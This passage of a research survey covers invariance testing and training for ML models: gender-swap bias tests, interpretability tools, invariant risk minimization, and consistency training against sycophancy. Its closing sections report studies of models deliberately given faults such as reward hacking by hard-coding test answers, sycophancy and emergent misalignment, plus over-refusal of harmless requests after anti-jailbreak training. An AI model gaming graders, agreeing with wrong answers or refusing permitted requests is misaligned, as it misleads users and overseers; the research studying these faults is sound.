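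Yang and colleagues explain this by noting that every edit to a text is a compound treatment. Replacing "he" with "she" changes both the patient's gender and the wording, and a model may react to either. The paraphrase used for comparison also has to change as many words as the edit does. In their test of another model, the share of changed answers to one question rose from 6% when paraphrases changed 5% of the words to 14% when they changed 60%. The equal-number deletions in the road scenes served the same purpose.

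Random variation in the model's output can also change its answers, but controlling for that alone is not enough. The researchers tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model from an earlier study of medical triage. In 14 of them, the edit had more effect than rerunning the same prompt, but in 12 of those 14, its effect was indistinguishable from that of a paraphrase. The Causal Sensitivity Score includes neither comparison, so some of the updates it rewards may have come from advice that varies anyway.

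A model fails the invariance test on a question if its diagnosis changes with the patient's gender, even if paraphrasing the question also changes the diagnosis. In that case, the fault may be a general sensitivity to wording, which would need a different remedy from gender bias.

A model can be biased even when a gender swap and a paraphrase change its decisions equally often. Suppose a model decides whether to refer 100 men to a specialist. Rewriting their records to describe women changes 14 decisions, and so does paraphrasing the records. The paraphrases might add seven referrals and remove seven, leaving the total unchanged, while the gender swap removes 14. Women would then get 14 fewer referrals than otherwise identical men. Yang and colleagues therefore also measure the direction of the change. They asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing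 the subject of a biography from a man to a woman lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.49, which would cut a 50% probability to 38%.

### What an unchanged answer needs for comparison

Very few of those biographies were evenly balanced. The model was usually so sure of its answer that the gender swap changed it only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. The bias was clear in the probabilities but was usually too small to change the answer.

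One question in the triage study was whether the patient needed resources such as lab tests or a specialist referral. An 8-billion-parameter model answered yes for 99 of 100 patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed no more answers than paraphrasing did, but few edits of any kind could have changed an answer, because nearly all were a firm yes. The gender swap therefore needs to be compared with a sensitivity test as well as a paraphrase. Three invented models show how to interpret these comparisons together.

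| Answers changed out of 100 | Paraphrase | Gender swapped | Decisive symptom changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 2 | 90 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model C | 14 | 15 | 80 |

Models A and B both keep 98 answers when the patient's gender changes. For model A, this is good evidence that it bases its answers on the symptoms and not on gender. Model B keeps nearly all its answers whatever the tester changes, so its 98 unchanged answers are almost no evidence about whether it uses gender. Model C uses the symptoms but is unstable, so its 15 changed answers are hardly evidence of a gender bias.

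To run a similar check on their own method, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked two models, "Is this patient male?" The answers changed in 87% and 96% of cases, so the models did detect the edit. But their triage answers changed no more after a gender swap than after a paraphrase. With only 100 patients, the test could have missed a small effect. Some paraphrases may also have altered the medical meaning slightly, which would make a real effect harder to detect.

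### Can interpretability tools predict the effect of an edit?

All these tests begin with a person's list of features that might matter. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system developed at Anthropic that makes the list automatically. It samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, and a language model picks out surprising behaviour. An AI agent then proposes explanations and tests them by editing the prompt and sampling again.

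In one case, the model Gemma 3 had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the misleading names had been influencing the answer.

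The researchers used such experiments to test interpretability tools, which use a network's activations to infer what it is computing. They gave another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was at most 15. They tried to exclude edits that changed several things at once, and removed 139 of the last 1,433 test items for this reason.

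| What the predictor could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle (answers questions about activations) | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder (describes activations in words) | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder (lists active features) | 0.812 |

The score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen edit that had an effect above a randomly chosen edit that had none, so guessing would score 0.5. None of the tools helped. They also didn't help with a second target model or with two other predictors. One of those predictors, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, scoring 0.654 instead of 0.793.

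The tools influenced the predictions mostly by making the predictor expect that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect. Someone who used this tool to decide which features a model ignores would have wrongly dismissed a feature more often than someone without it.

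Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. A language model that searched the autoencoder's descriptions found a statement of this causal link for only 3 of 479 edits that had an effect. Similarly, the saliency maps in Pong highlighted the opponent's paddle but didn't show what the agent used it for.

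The study left out tools that intervene on the network, such as activation patching, because using them comes close to running the experiment. It also covered mostly simple behaviour. Anyone who can edit the prompt can test the effect directly and doesn't need a tool to predict it. Interpretability tools are most useful where no clean edit exists, for example when researchers want to know whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. In a post accompanying the paper, Karvonen and colleagues say that the result does not rule out such uses. But they would treat causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better where their answers can be checked.

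## Training for invariance across environments: the coloured digits

Editing an input tests one feature at a time, and only features that someone already suspects. Another approach compares data from several environments and keeps only the relations that hold in all of them, so it doesn't require a list of nuisance features. The approach grew out of a statistical method for finding causes.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a property of causal models. Suppose we predict a quantity Y from all its direct causes. A new environment may change how often each cause takes each value, but as long as nothing interferes with Y itself, Y still depends on its causes in the same way. This may no longer hold if we leave out a cause or use an effect of Y as a predictor.

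Their method, invariant causal prediction, uses this property to find the causes of Y. It takes every possible set of variables, fits a model of Y to each, and tests whether the same model holds in all the environments. It reports only the variables that appear in every set that passes. Suppose the sets {A, B} and {A, C} pass and all others fail. One of the two should be the set of true causes, so A must be a cause, while B and C remain uncertain. If the environments differ too little or not at all, too many sets pass for them to have any variable in common, and the method reports nothing instead of giving a wrong answer.

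One of their examples comes from experiments that switched off genes. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in these experiments than in ordinary cells, so a model with no predictors failed the test. Once the model included the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. The researchers did not need to know which genes each experiment had affected, as long as no experiment had interfered with YMR321C directly.

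The method needs a list of meaningful variables, and each added variable doubles the number of sets. An image has thousands of pixels, and no single pixel is the reason a picture shows a cow.

### Learning features that stay predictive

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, keep the idea but let a network find the variables. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) divides a predictor into a function Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a function w, which turns them into a prediction. Writing R^e for the average loss in environment e, the objective is

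minimise Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w is the best possible predictor from Φ in every training environment.

For the usual losses, the condition means that the average correct answer, given the features, is the same in each environment where those features occur:

E[Y^e | Φ(X^e) = h] = E[Y^e′ | Φ(X^e′) = h].

In the paper's first example, Y is the sum of a cause and some noise, and an effect is the sum of Y and a little more noise. The cause and the noise in Y have the same variance, which is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. A regression on both variables gives the effect a weight of 10/11 in the first and 20/21 in the second. A regression on the cause alone gives it a weight of 1 in both, so only the cause satisfies the condition. In a new environment where the effect is fixed at a million, the regression on both variables would be far off.

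The exact problem is hard to solve because every condition is an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and replaces the conditions with a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (dR^e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

The derivative measures whether making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in that environment. If it is zero in every environment, this slight rescaling would not reduce the loss in any of them. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty.

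### Why ordinary training prefers colour

To test IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues coloured the images in a standard set of handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. In training, images labelled 1 were usually red and images labelled 0 were usually green. The colour disagreed with the label in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

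A rule based on shape is right 75% of the time in every environment. A rule based on colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, or 85% on average if they are equally large, but only 10% of the time in the test. When the two rules disagree in training, the colour rule is right about 65% of the time. Ordinary training only minimises the average loss, so it favours a model that relies mainly on colour.

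This result depends on the wrong labels. Without them, shape would always predict the label correctly, and a network that learned shape could not improve by using colour. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge more generally that when some rule makes no errors, ordinary training on data from many environments may also find it.

The next table shows why IRM should reject colour. It gives the probability that the label is 1, assuming both labels are equally common.

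| What the predictor uses | Colour wrong in 20% | Colour wrong in 10% | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape: a high digit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Colour: red | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Both: a red high digit | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Both: a red low digit | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Only shape has the same relationship to the label in both training environments. The practical penalty also reflects this, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the labels are −1 and +1 and the loss is half the squared error. On the combined training data, the best rule using only colour then predicts ±0.7, and the best rule using only shape predicts ±0.5.

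| Rule | Losses in the two training environments | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, ±0.7 | 0.325 and 0.185 | 0.07 and −0.07 |
| Shape, ±0.5 | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0 and 0 |

The colour rule has a total loss of 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the shape rule, so ordinary training selects the colour rule. But the colour rule's penalty is λ(0.07² + 0.07²) = 0.0098λ. When λ is greater than about 24.5, the shape rule has the lower sum of loss and penalty.

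Arjovsky and colleagues got the following accuracies from trained networks.

| Training | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ordinary network probably memorised some of the wrong labels, because its training accuracy of 87.4% is slightly higher than any rule based on shape and colour could be expected to achieve. IRM closed most of the gap in test accuracy between the ordinary network and the network that could not see colour. But its accuracy dropped by 3.9 points from training to test, so it probably still used colour a little.

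The comparison also favoured IRM because, according to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Arjovsky and colleagues chose its settings partly by its results in the test environment. With randomly chosen settings, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training. But someone who chose among the resulting networks using only the training environments would have picked one with a higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero.

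### A fixed relation is not a fixed answer

IRM requires the relation between features and correct answers to stay the same across environments. It does not require the model's answer to stay the same when the input changes, and training never recolours a digit. If colour had been wrong in exactly 10% of images in both training environments, "red means 1" would have met the requirement, as would the colour rule that worked in both parcel warehouses.

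The condition also allows a predictor to be sensitive to shape. A rule based on shape correctly changes its answer when a 3 becomes an 8. A low penalty therefore shows that a predictor's features were about equally reliable in the training environments. To find out whether the predictor ignores the colour of a particular digit, a tester has to recolour digits.

### When the practical penalty accepts colour

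*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that IRMv1 can accept a predictor that the exact condition would reject. The paper's example reduces each image to two features, shape and colour. Shape gives the wrong label 10% of the time, and colour gives the wrong label 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other.

Let the predictor's score in favour of the shape's label be a when colour agrees with shape and b when it disagrees. If colour is wrong with probability β, the derivative is zero when

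a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

The intended solution is a = b = 0.8, which ignores colour, but a = 0.956 and b = 0.294 also satisfy the equation. Both sides are linear in β, so a solution that holds for two values of β holds for all values. More training environments of this kind therefore cannot rule out the second solution.

The penalty does not detect the problem because errors in opposite directions cancel. When colour is wrong 20% of the time, the correct average scores are 0.946 and 0.385, so the predictor is slightly too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. Rescaling all the scores would therefore not help on balance. The exact condition applies to each score separately, and this predictor fails it because the correct averages change to 0.929 and 0.5 in the other environment.

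| | Ordinary training | Exact IRM | Practical version, very large λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, colour wrong in 20% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss, colour wrong in 25% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss, colour wrong in 90% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The practical version does worse in the new environment than ordinary training. However, all three predictors choose the label that shape suggests, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment. A tester who recoloured digits and recorded only the labels would find no fault in any of them. A tester who also recorded the scores would see the difference, because recolouring can move the practical version's score from 0.956 to 0.294. When the researchers trained real networks on coloured digits with these error rates, IRM did about as badly as ordinary training, but not worse.

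Limited data also make λ hard to choose. If samples from three environments have wrong labels in 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of images instead of exactly 25%, with similar small deviations for colour, a very large λ leads to a predictor that always outputs zero. A small λ lets the predictor keep using colour, and the paper notes that nobody has a principled way to choose a value in between.

### Too few environments

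Even the exact version of IRM can fail if there are too few environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) assumes that some features have a fixed relation to the label and that others, called environmental features, have a relation that varies between environments. All the features follow a bell curve around their averages, and the input is a linear mixture of them.

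Suppose there are two environmental features, colour and background brightness. The table gives their averages for images with label +1, and the averages for label −1 have the opposite signs. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1.

| Environment | Colour | Brightness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Second training environment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| New environment | −1 | −2 | −3 |

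Neither colour nor brightness has a stable relation to the label, but their sum has exactly the same relation to it in both training environments, so IRM does not penalise its use. A rule based on the sum is wrong about 0.2% of the time, while a rule based on shape is wrong about 16% of the time if shape has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. IRM therefore favours the sum, which predicts the wrong label in the new environment.

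Adding the new environment to the training data would solve the problem, because no combination of colour and brightness has the same relation to the label in all three. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for a linear model. Leaving aside some degenerate cases, IRM recovers the intended predictor if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its best solution uses environmental features. The coloured digits have one such feature and two training environments, so IRM's success on them is expected, although they don't fit the linear model exactly.

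The result is worse for IRM when the input is a non-linear mixture. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features on nearly all the training data but uses them on inputs unlike those in training. Its penalty is tiny, yet it is almost always wrong in some environments where the correlations are reversed. Excluding it requires training environments that roughly cover all the possibilities, and with those, ordinary training should do about as well as IRM. They prove that this predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it.

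Arjovsky and colleagues gave conditions for recovering stable features. As *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out, both Φ and w must be linear. The environments must also differ in sufficiently varied ways, and there must be about d − r + d/r of them, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number of independent features that Φ keeps. With d = 100 and r = 10, the formula gives 100 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They also say they could not prove a non-linear version.

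*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives some support to their optimism. In its two-fact model, any two different training environments are enough for the exact version of IRM. Almost any two are also enough when there are finitely many possible inputs and the environments belong to a family that varies smoothly enough, but the new environment must belong to that family too. Splitting one dataset into random halves doesn't produce environments that differ in a useful way, and Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting it by an arbitrary variable can destroy the relation one hopes to find.

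### Why the right penalty depends on cause and effect

Counterfactual invariance requires the prediction for each input to stay the same when only the nuisance feature changes, which IRM does not require. Ordinary data contain only one version of each input, so nobody can check this directly. Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data, and penalise networks for violating them. Their method needs only one environment, but it also needs a record of the nuisance feature and knowledge of what causes what.

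Suppose we want to infer a film's rating from a review, and the film's genre should not matter. Here the label causes the features, because reviewers write the text to explain their rating. If 70% of the comedy reviews and 30% of the horror reviews are positive, a perfect predictor labels the same percentages positive. A penalty for any overall difference between genres would therefore penalise this predictor, even though it makes no errors. The correct penalty compares predictions for comedies and horror films only among reviews with the same rating, where the perfect predictor gives the same output for both genres.

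The reverse is true if we want to predict whether readers will find a product review helpful, and the review's sentiment should not matter. Here the features cause the label, because readers judge the text. Suppose half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are detailed. All the positive reviews are about books, whose buyers give helpful votes generously, and all the negative ones are about clothing.

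| Share of reviews that readers find helpful | Detailed | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (books) | 90% | 50% |
| Negative (clothing) | 50% | 10% |

A predictor that uses only detail predicts "helpful" for half the positive reviews and half the negative ones, so it passes an overall comparison. But among the reviews that readers found helpful, 64% of the positive ones are detailed (90 out of 140), compared with 83% of the negative ones (50 out of 60). A penalty that compared reviews with the same label would therefore penalize this predictor even though it ignores sentiment. However, if the link between sentiment and helpfulness comes only from how somebody selected the data, and sentiment adds no real information, the comparison within labels is the correct one.

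Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews. In one experiment, the words "the" and "a" carried an artificial marker that was correlated with the rating. Changing the marker flipped 1.4% of predictions after training with the correct penalty, and 2.8% at best after training with the wrong one. In another experiment, where the label was the product's category, the wrong penalty made the network more sensitive to changes in sentiment than it was with no penalty.

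The robot that sorted by colour and weight showed that passing such comparisons does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. Full invariance can also require a predictor to ignore useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer review, and readers in every environment may find longer reviews more helpful. A predictor that is counterfactually invariant to sentiment has to ignore the part of the length that depends on enthusiasm, even though that part would help it predict helpfulness.

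### From predictions to policies

Arjovsky and colleagues suggest treating reinforcement learning episodes as environments, so that policies learn "the invariant part of behaviour leading to reward". The most direct translation of IRM would look for features φ and a single decision rule π that earns the highest reward those features allow in every training environment.

That translation is too weak. Suppose the coin in CoinRun lies by the end wall in 99% of the levels in one environment and 90% in another. For an agent that uses only its own position, running right is the best action in both, so this policy satisfies the condition. Likewise, "red means 1" is the best guess from colour in both training environments of the coloured digits, and IRM rules out colour only because the probabilities differ. A version for policies would therefore have to compare an action's expected reward across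 environments. For running to the wall, this is 0.99 of a coin in one and 0.90 in the other. Even this comparison would not help if the coin were always by the wall, because the expected reward would be the same in both environments.

IRM can apply more directly in imitation learning, where the expert's action serves as the label. Suppose a driver who is braking is still braking a moment later 98% of the time in a city with slow traffic lights and 90% of the time in another. If a pedestrian in the road makes drivers brake equally often in both cities, IRM can keep the pedestrian as a feature and reject the brake light, which shows that the driver was already braking. But the relation between speed and braking probably differs between the cities too, so IRM might also reject speed, which a driving policy needs.

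A policy also affects which data it receives. The maze agents that relied on location had settled into one route for each signal, so location predicted the correct goal on every trip. Comparing thousands of such trips would not reveal that the relationship between location and goal was unstable. The environments have to include trips on which something pushes the agent off its route.

### Discarding too much

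Training for invariance can also remove reliable features. *DivIL* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) calls this over-invariance and defines it as keeping only some of the reliable features, which predict the label as well as the full set in training but not in the test environment. For example, a classifier might recognise cows by their horns alone if every cow in training had them, and then fail on cows without horns. Excessive invariance in image classifiers has a similar effect, because a classifier cannot respond to changes in features it has discarded.

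Wang and colleagues looked for over-invariance in artificial data with eight reliable features and eight unreliable ones. They trained networks with IRMv1 and with VREx, which penalises differences in loss between environments. They then measured how strongly each network responded to different groups of reliable features. The responses were very uneven, and in some cases a group had little influence.

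This is weak evidence that the invariance penalty was at fault. Even the noisiest of the eight reliable features had an average of 10 or −10, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 5, so it alone could predict the label about 98% of the time. A network that uses a few of these features gains little from the others, even without a penalty. The definition also depends on the test environment, so nobody can tell from the training data alone which features the network should have kept.

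Their remedy adds a second training task, in which the network learns to match two randomly altered copies of the same input. This encourages it to keep more detail. They report that the added task improved several invariance methods across 12 datasets of text, images and graphs.

### Text classifiers in 2026

The most favourable recent evidence for IRM comes from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, November 2026), a study of text classifiers. The researchers created shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. Each shortcut was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or resulted from how the researchers selected the examples. Its strength differed between two training environments, and its direction reversed in the test.

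IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations. The smallest improvement was from 62.2% to 69.1%, and the largest from 14.7% to 72.8%. But IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on new data from the training environments, where the shortcut still worked. Even a slight difference between the environments helped, but IRM needed some difference to work.

Another experiment used real biographies, in which gender is correlated with profession. The examples were selected so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the correlation was reversed in the test. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ordinary training to 78.8% with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals it rose only from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

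Another experiment came close to a direct invariance test. The researchers inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive reviews and Adam Sandler usually in negative ones. They then tested the same reviews with no added name, with the name usually paired with the review's sentiment, and with the other name.

| Name in the review | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, IRM with λ = 100 |
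|---|---|---|
| None added | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Matches the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Contradicts the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM made the classifier much less dependent on the names, but also less accurate on unaltered reviews. With λ = 10, IRM was slightly more accurate than ordinary training across all the test reviews (74.5% against 73.9%), but misleading names still lowered its accuracy by 14.6 points. Grunenwald and colleagues caution that opposite effects in positive and negative reviews partly cancel in these averages, so the classifier may depend on the names more than the table shows.

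These experiments suited IRM because the researchers knew the shortcut, built environments in which its strength varied, and trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model. Grunenwald and colleagues note that earlier studies of language tasks found little or no benefit from IRM in naturally occurring environments, such as different genres of text. They conclude that IRM's success depends more on whether the environments expose a shortcut than on where the shortcut comes from.

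David Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, accepts in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence for IRM's superiority over ordinary training "was limited". He attributes this to the difficulty of the optimisation and the small amount of information in a label. For example, the label "waterbird" doesn't show whether the classifier used the bird or the water. A language model's written reasoning might show which features it used, if that reasoning faithfully describes how the model reached its answer.

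Lopez-Paz therefore proposes treating different contexts for a question as environments. For example, a model could assess a patient's symptoms from the perspectives of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist, then extract what the three answers have in common. If they have nothing in common, it should decline to answer. Lopez-Paz only sketches this proposal and reports no experiments. Lopez-Paz also points out that the contexts are not independent sources, because a model that learned a falsehood in training may repeat it in all of them.

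## Language models trained to give consistent answers

IRM compares environments to look for shortcuts. When developers already know which feature should make no difference, they can instead add that feature to a prompt and train the model to answer as it did without the feature. This is a form of consistency training, which trains a model to give matching outputs across related inputs or sampling procedures, usually without correct answers as labels. It requires few resources because the model generates its own training data. It is often used to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

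### An answer that follows the user's opinion

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for the largest number that divides both 48 and 18, and it correctly answers 6. Somebody else asks the same question but adds "I think it's 8", and the chatbot answers 8. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat sycophancy as a failure of invariance. Their condition is

f(g(x)) = f(x) for every x,

where x is the question, g(x) is the same question with the user's opinion added, and f gives the model's answer. A tester has to compare replies to detect the failure, because an answer of 8 on its own could be a mistake in arithmetic.

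The same chatbot can also look too insensitive. Suppose a tester changes the proposed answer from 6 to 8 and records only whether the chatbot confirms it. The chatbot says "that's right" both times, although its verdict should have changed. The number it accepts as correct has also changed, when it should have stayed the same. A chatbot that agrees with every user always gives the same verdict, so making it more consistent will not necessarily stop it from agreeing with wrong answers.

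A user's message can also mix opinion with evidence. In "I think it's a migraine, because light hurts my eyes", the symptom should affect the answer but the user's guess should not. Someone has to separate the two before training.

### Matching outputs or matching activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of making a model ignore the user's opinion. Both start from a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and a version of it in which the user favours a wrong answer. In output-level training, the model answers the clean prompt, and the developers then fine-tune it to give the same response to the version with the opinion. Activation-level training uses no responses. It makes the network's activations on the two prompts more alike by minimising the average of

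‖h(prompt with opinion; new weights) − h(clean prompt; original weights)‖²

over all layers and over the stretch of text that the two prompts share at the end, where h stands for the activations.

Activation patching had suggested that this could work. Overwriting a small model's activations on the prompt with those from the clean version raised how often it avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Patching only one layer raised it to 65%.

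The table shows how often five models avoided the wrong answer that the user suggested, on a large multiple-choice test called MMLU.

| Model | Before training | Output-level | Activation-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
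| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Both methods clearly helped the four Gemma models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, output-level training helped a little, but the gain from activation-level training was within the margin of error. Gemini's accuracy on the unmodified questions fell from 90.3% to 89.1% with output-level training and to 87.8% with activation-level training.

These figures need a baseline, just as a gender swap needs to be compared with a paraphrase, because a model can pick the user's wrong answer through its own error. Gemini got 9.7% of the unmodified questions wrong. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would have picked the suggested one about 3% of the time without the user's influence. It picked that option 14.0% of the time before training and 10.8% after output-level training, so by this rough estimate, training removed about a third of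 the user's influence. By the same reasoning, the ceiling for the smallest Gemma model is about 87%. Patching every layer gave 86%, so it removed nearly all of the user's influence.

Gemini did worse when Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of its own. It avoided the user's wrong answer less often than before (81.4%), and its accuracy on the unmodified questions dropped to 66.4%.

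The two methods also changed the network differently. In a test on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, output-level training made the activations on the two prompts less alike, even though the model learned to answer both the same way. Activation-level training made the activations more alike but hardly changed how well the model predicted the clean-prompt response word for word.

Training a model to ignore one feature of a prompt can make it ignore others that should change its answer. In other experiments, Irpan and colleagues trained models to keep refusing harmful requests whatever text surrounded them. On one test, output-level training cut Gemini's compliance with harmful requests from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also answered fewer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with its rate on one test falling from 98.1% to 73.1%. The training data included cases where the model should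 keep refusing but none where it should stop. Irpan and colleagues report that milder settings did less damage, and they expect that adding examples of harmless requests would help.

### What happened to models with known faults

Consistency training copies a model's existing behaviour, so its effect should depend on what that behaviour is. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 models to which they had deliberately given a fault. They started from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and used four faults:

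- Reward hacking: the model games the way its work is graded, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them.
- Emergent misalignment: after training on subtly risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.
- Spurious correlation: the model rates a restaurant review as positive if it mentions the ambience.
- Sycophancy: after training on about 20 arithmetic problems in which it confirms a user's correct answer, the model confirms incorrect ones too.

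They then applied seven methods, including the output-level and activation-level training described above. In the other five, the faulty model wrote answers to new prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on a processed set of those answers. One method kept whichever of three answers the model was most confident in. Another generated three answers in different ways and used a separate ranking model to choose one. A third kept an answer only if it agreed with the model's answer in another format. A fourth had the model revise its draft, and a fifth had it attach a score to its own answer.

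The table shows the results. Changes are in percentage points, and a minus sign means that the fault became rarer.

| Fault | Average rate before | Runs that reduced it, all methods | Five self-labelling methods | Output-level | Activation-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 111 of 175 | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 115 of 160 | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
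| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 86 of 173 | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 43 of 174 | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment mostly decreased, and sycophancy increased in three-quarters of the runs. Reliance on the spurious correlation rose about as often as it fell. Results varied a lot between runs. For example, the method with the ranking model reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average but made it worse in about a fifth of runs.

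The large reductions in the last two columns may partly reflect damage to the models. They averaged 25.7% on MMLU after output-level training and 28.2% after activation-level training, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. A model that can no longer write a working program has little chance to cheat on the program's tests, but it can still tell a user "that's right". The paper's scores for the other five methods conflict (about 52% when grouped by method, but between 25% and 42% when grouped by starting model), so it is unclear how much of this damage the two methods caused.

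The effects also depended on model size and earlier training. In all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, the self-labelling methods increased reward hacking, by 23 points on average, and reduced emergent misalignment. Ten runs on two closely related models is a small sample, but it is enough to make extrapolating from small models unsafe. Among the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version and hardly changed in the version already trained to follow instructions.

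### Does choosing the best answer cause the change?

Several of these methods generate a few answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove when this makes a fault more common. Let S be an answer's score, let M be 1 if the answer shows the fault and 0 if not, and define

η(s) = P(M = 1 | S = s),

the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. If η never falls as the score rises, keeping the highest-scoring of k independent answers cannot make the fault rarer, and a larger k can only keep its rate the same or raise it. If η never rises, the reverse holds.

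Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic but only 20% of the low-scoring ones. A single answer is then sycophantic 40% of the time. With three candidates, the method keeps a low-scoring answer only if all three score low, which happens one time in eight. The rate among the answers it keeps is

7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 20% = 55%.

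With eight candidates, the rate is almost 60%. If the two percentages were swapped, choosing among three candidates would lower the rate from 40% to 25%. If 40% of answers were sycophantic at every score, choosing among any number of candidates would not change the rate.

The models were mostly close to this last case. When Africa and Mani sorted answers into ten groups by score, the rate of the fault usually varied by less than 10 points between groups. They also varied the number of candidates for three methods on one model with the reward-hacking fault. If selection were responsible, the effect should grow with the number of candidates and vanish with only one. Instead, the method that scores its own answers reduced reward hacking by 22.0% with one candidate and by 7.3% with sixteen. The method with the ranking model reduced it most with one candidate and increased it with two or four.

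Africa and Mani also fine-tuned models on a single answer to each prompt, generated by always taking the most likely next word, without scoring or choosing among candidates. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8, similar to the results of several consistency methods. They conclude that the main cause of such reductions is probably a shift in the distribution of training answers, which as a whole differ from what the model would otherwise produce, whichever candidate the method keeps. They do not claim a complete causal explanation.

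Sycophancy may be an exception. It fell by 0.7 points in this check but rose with four of the five self-labelling methods, so something beyond training on the model's own answers seems to contribute. The evidence is thin, since only one method differed significantly from the check in a direct comparison. Selection among answers is one possible cause, but the largest average increase, 7.8 points, came from the method in which the model revises its own draft and no such selection takes place.

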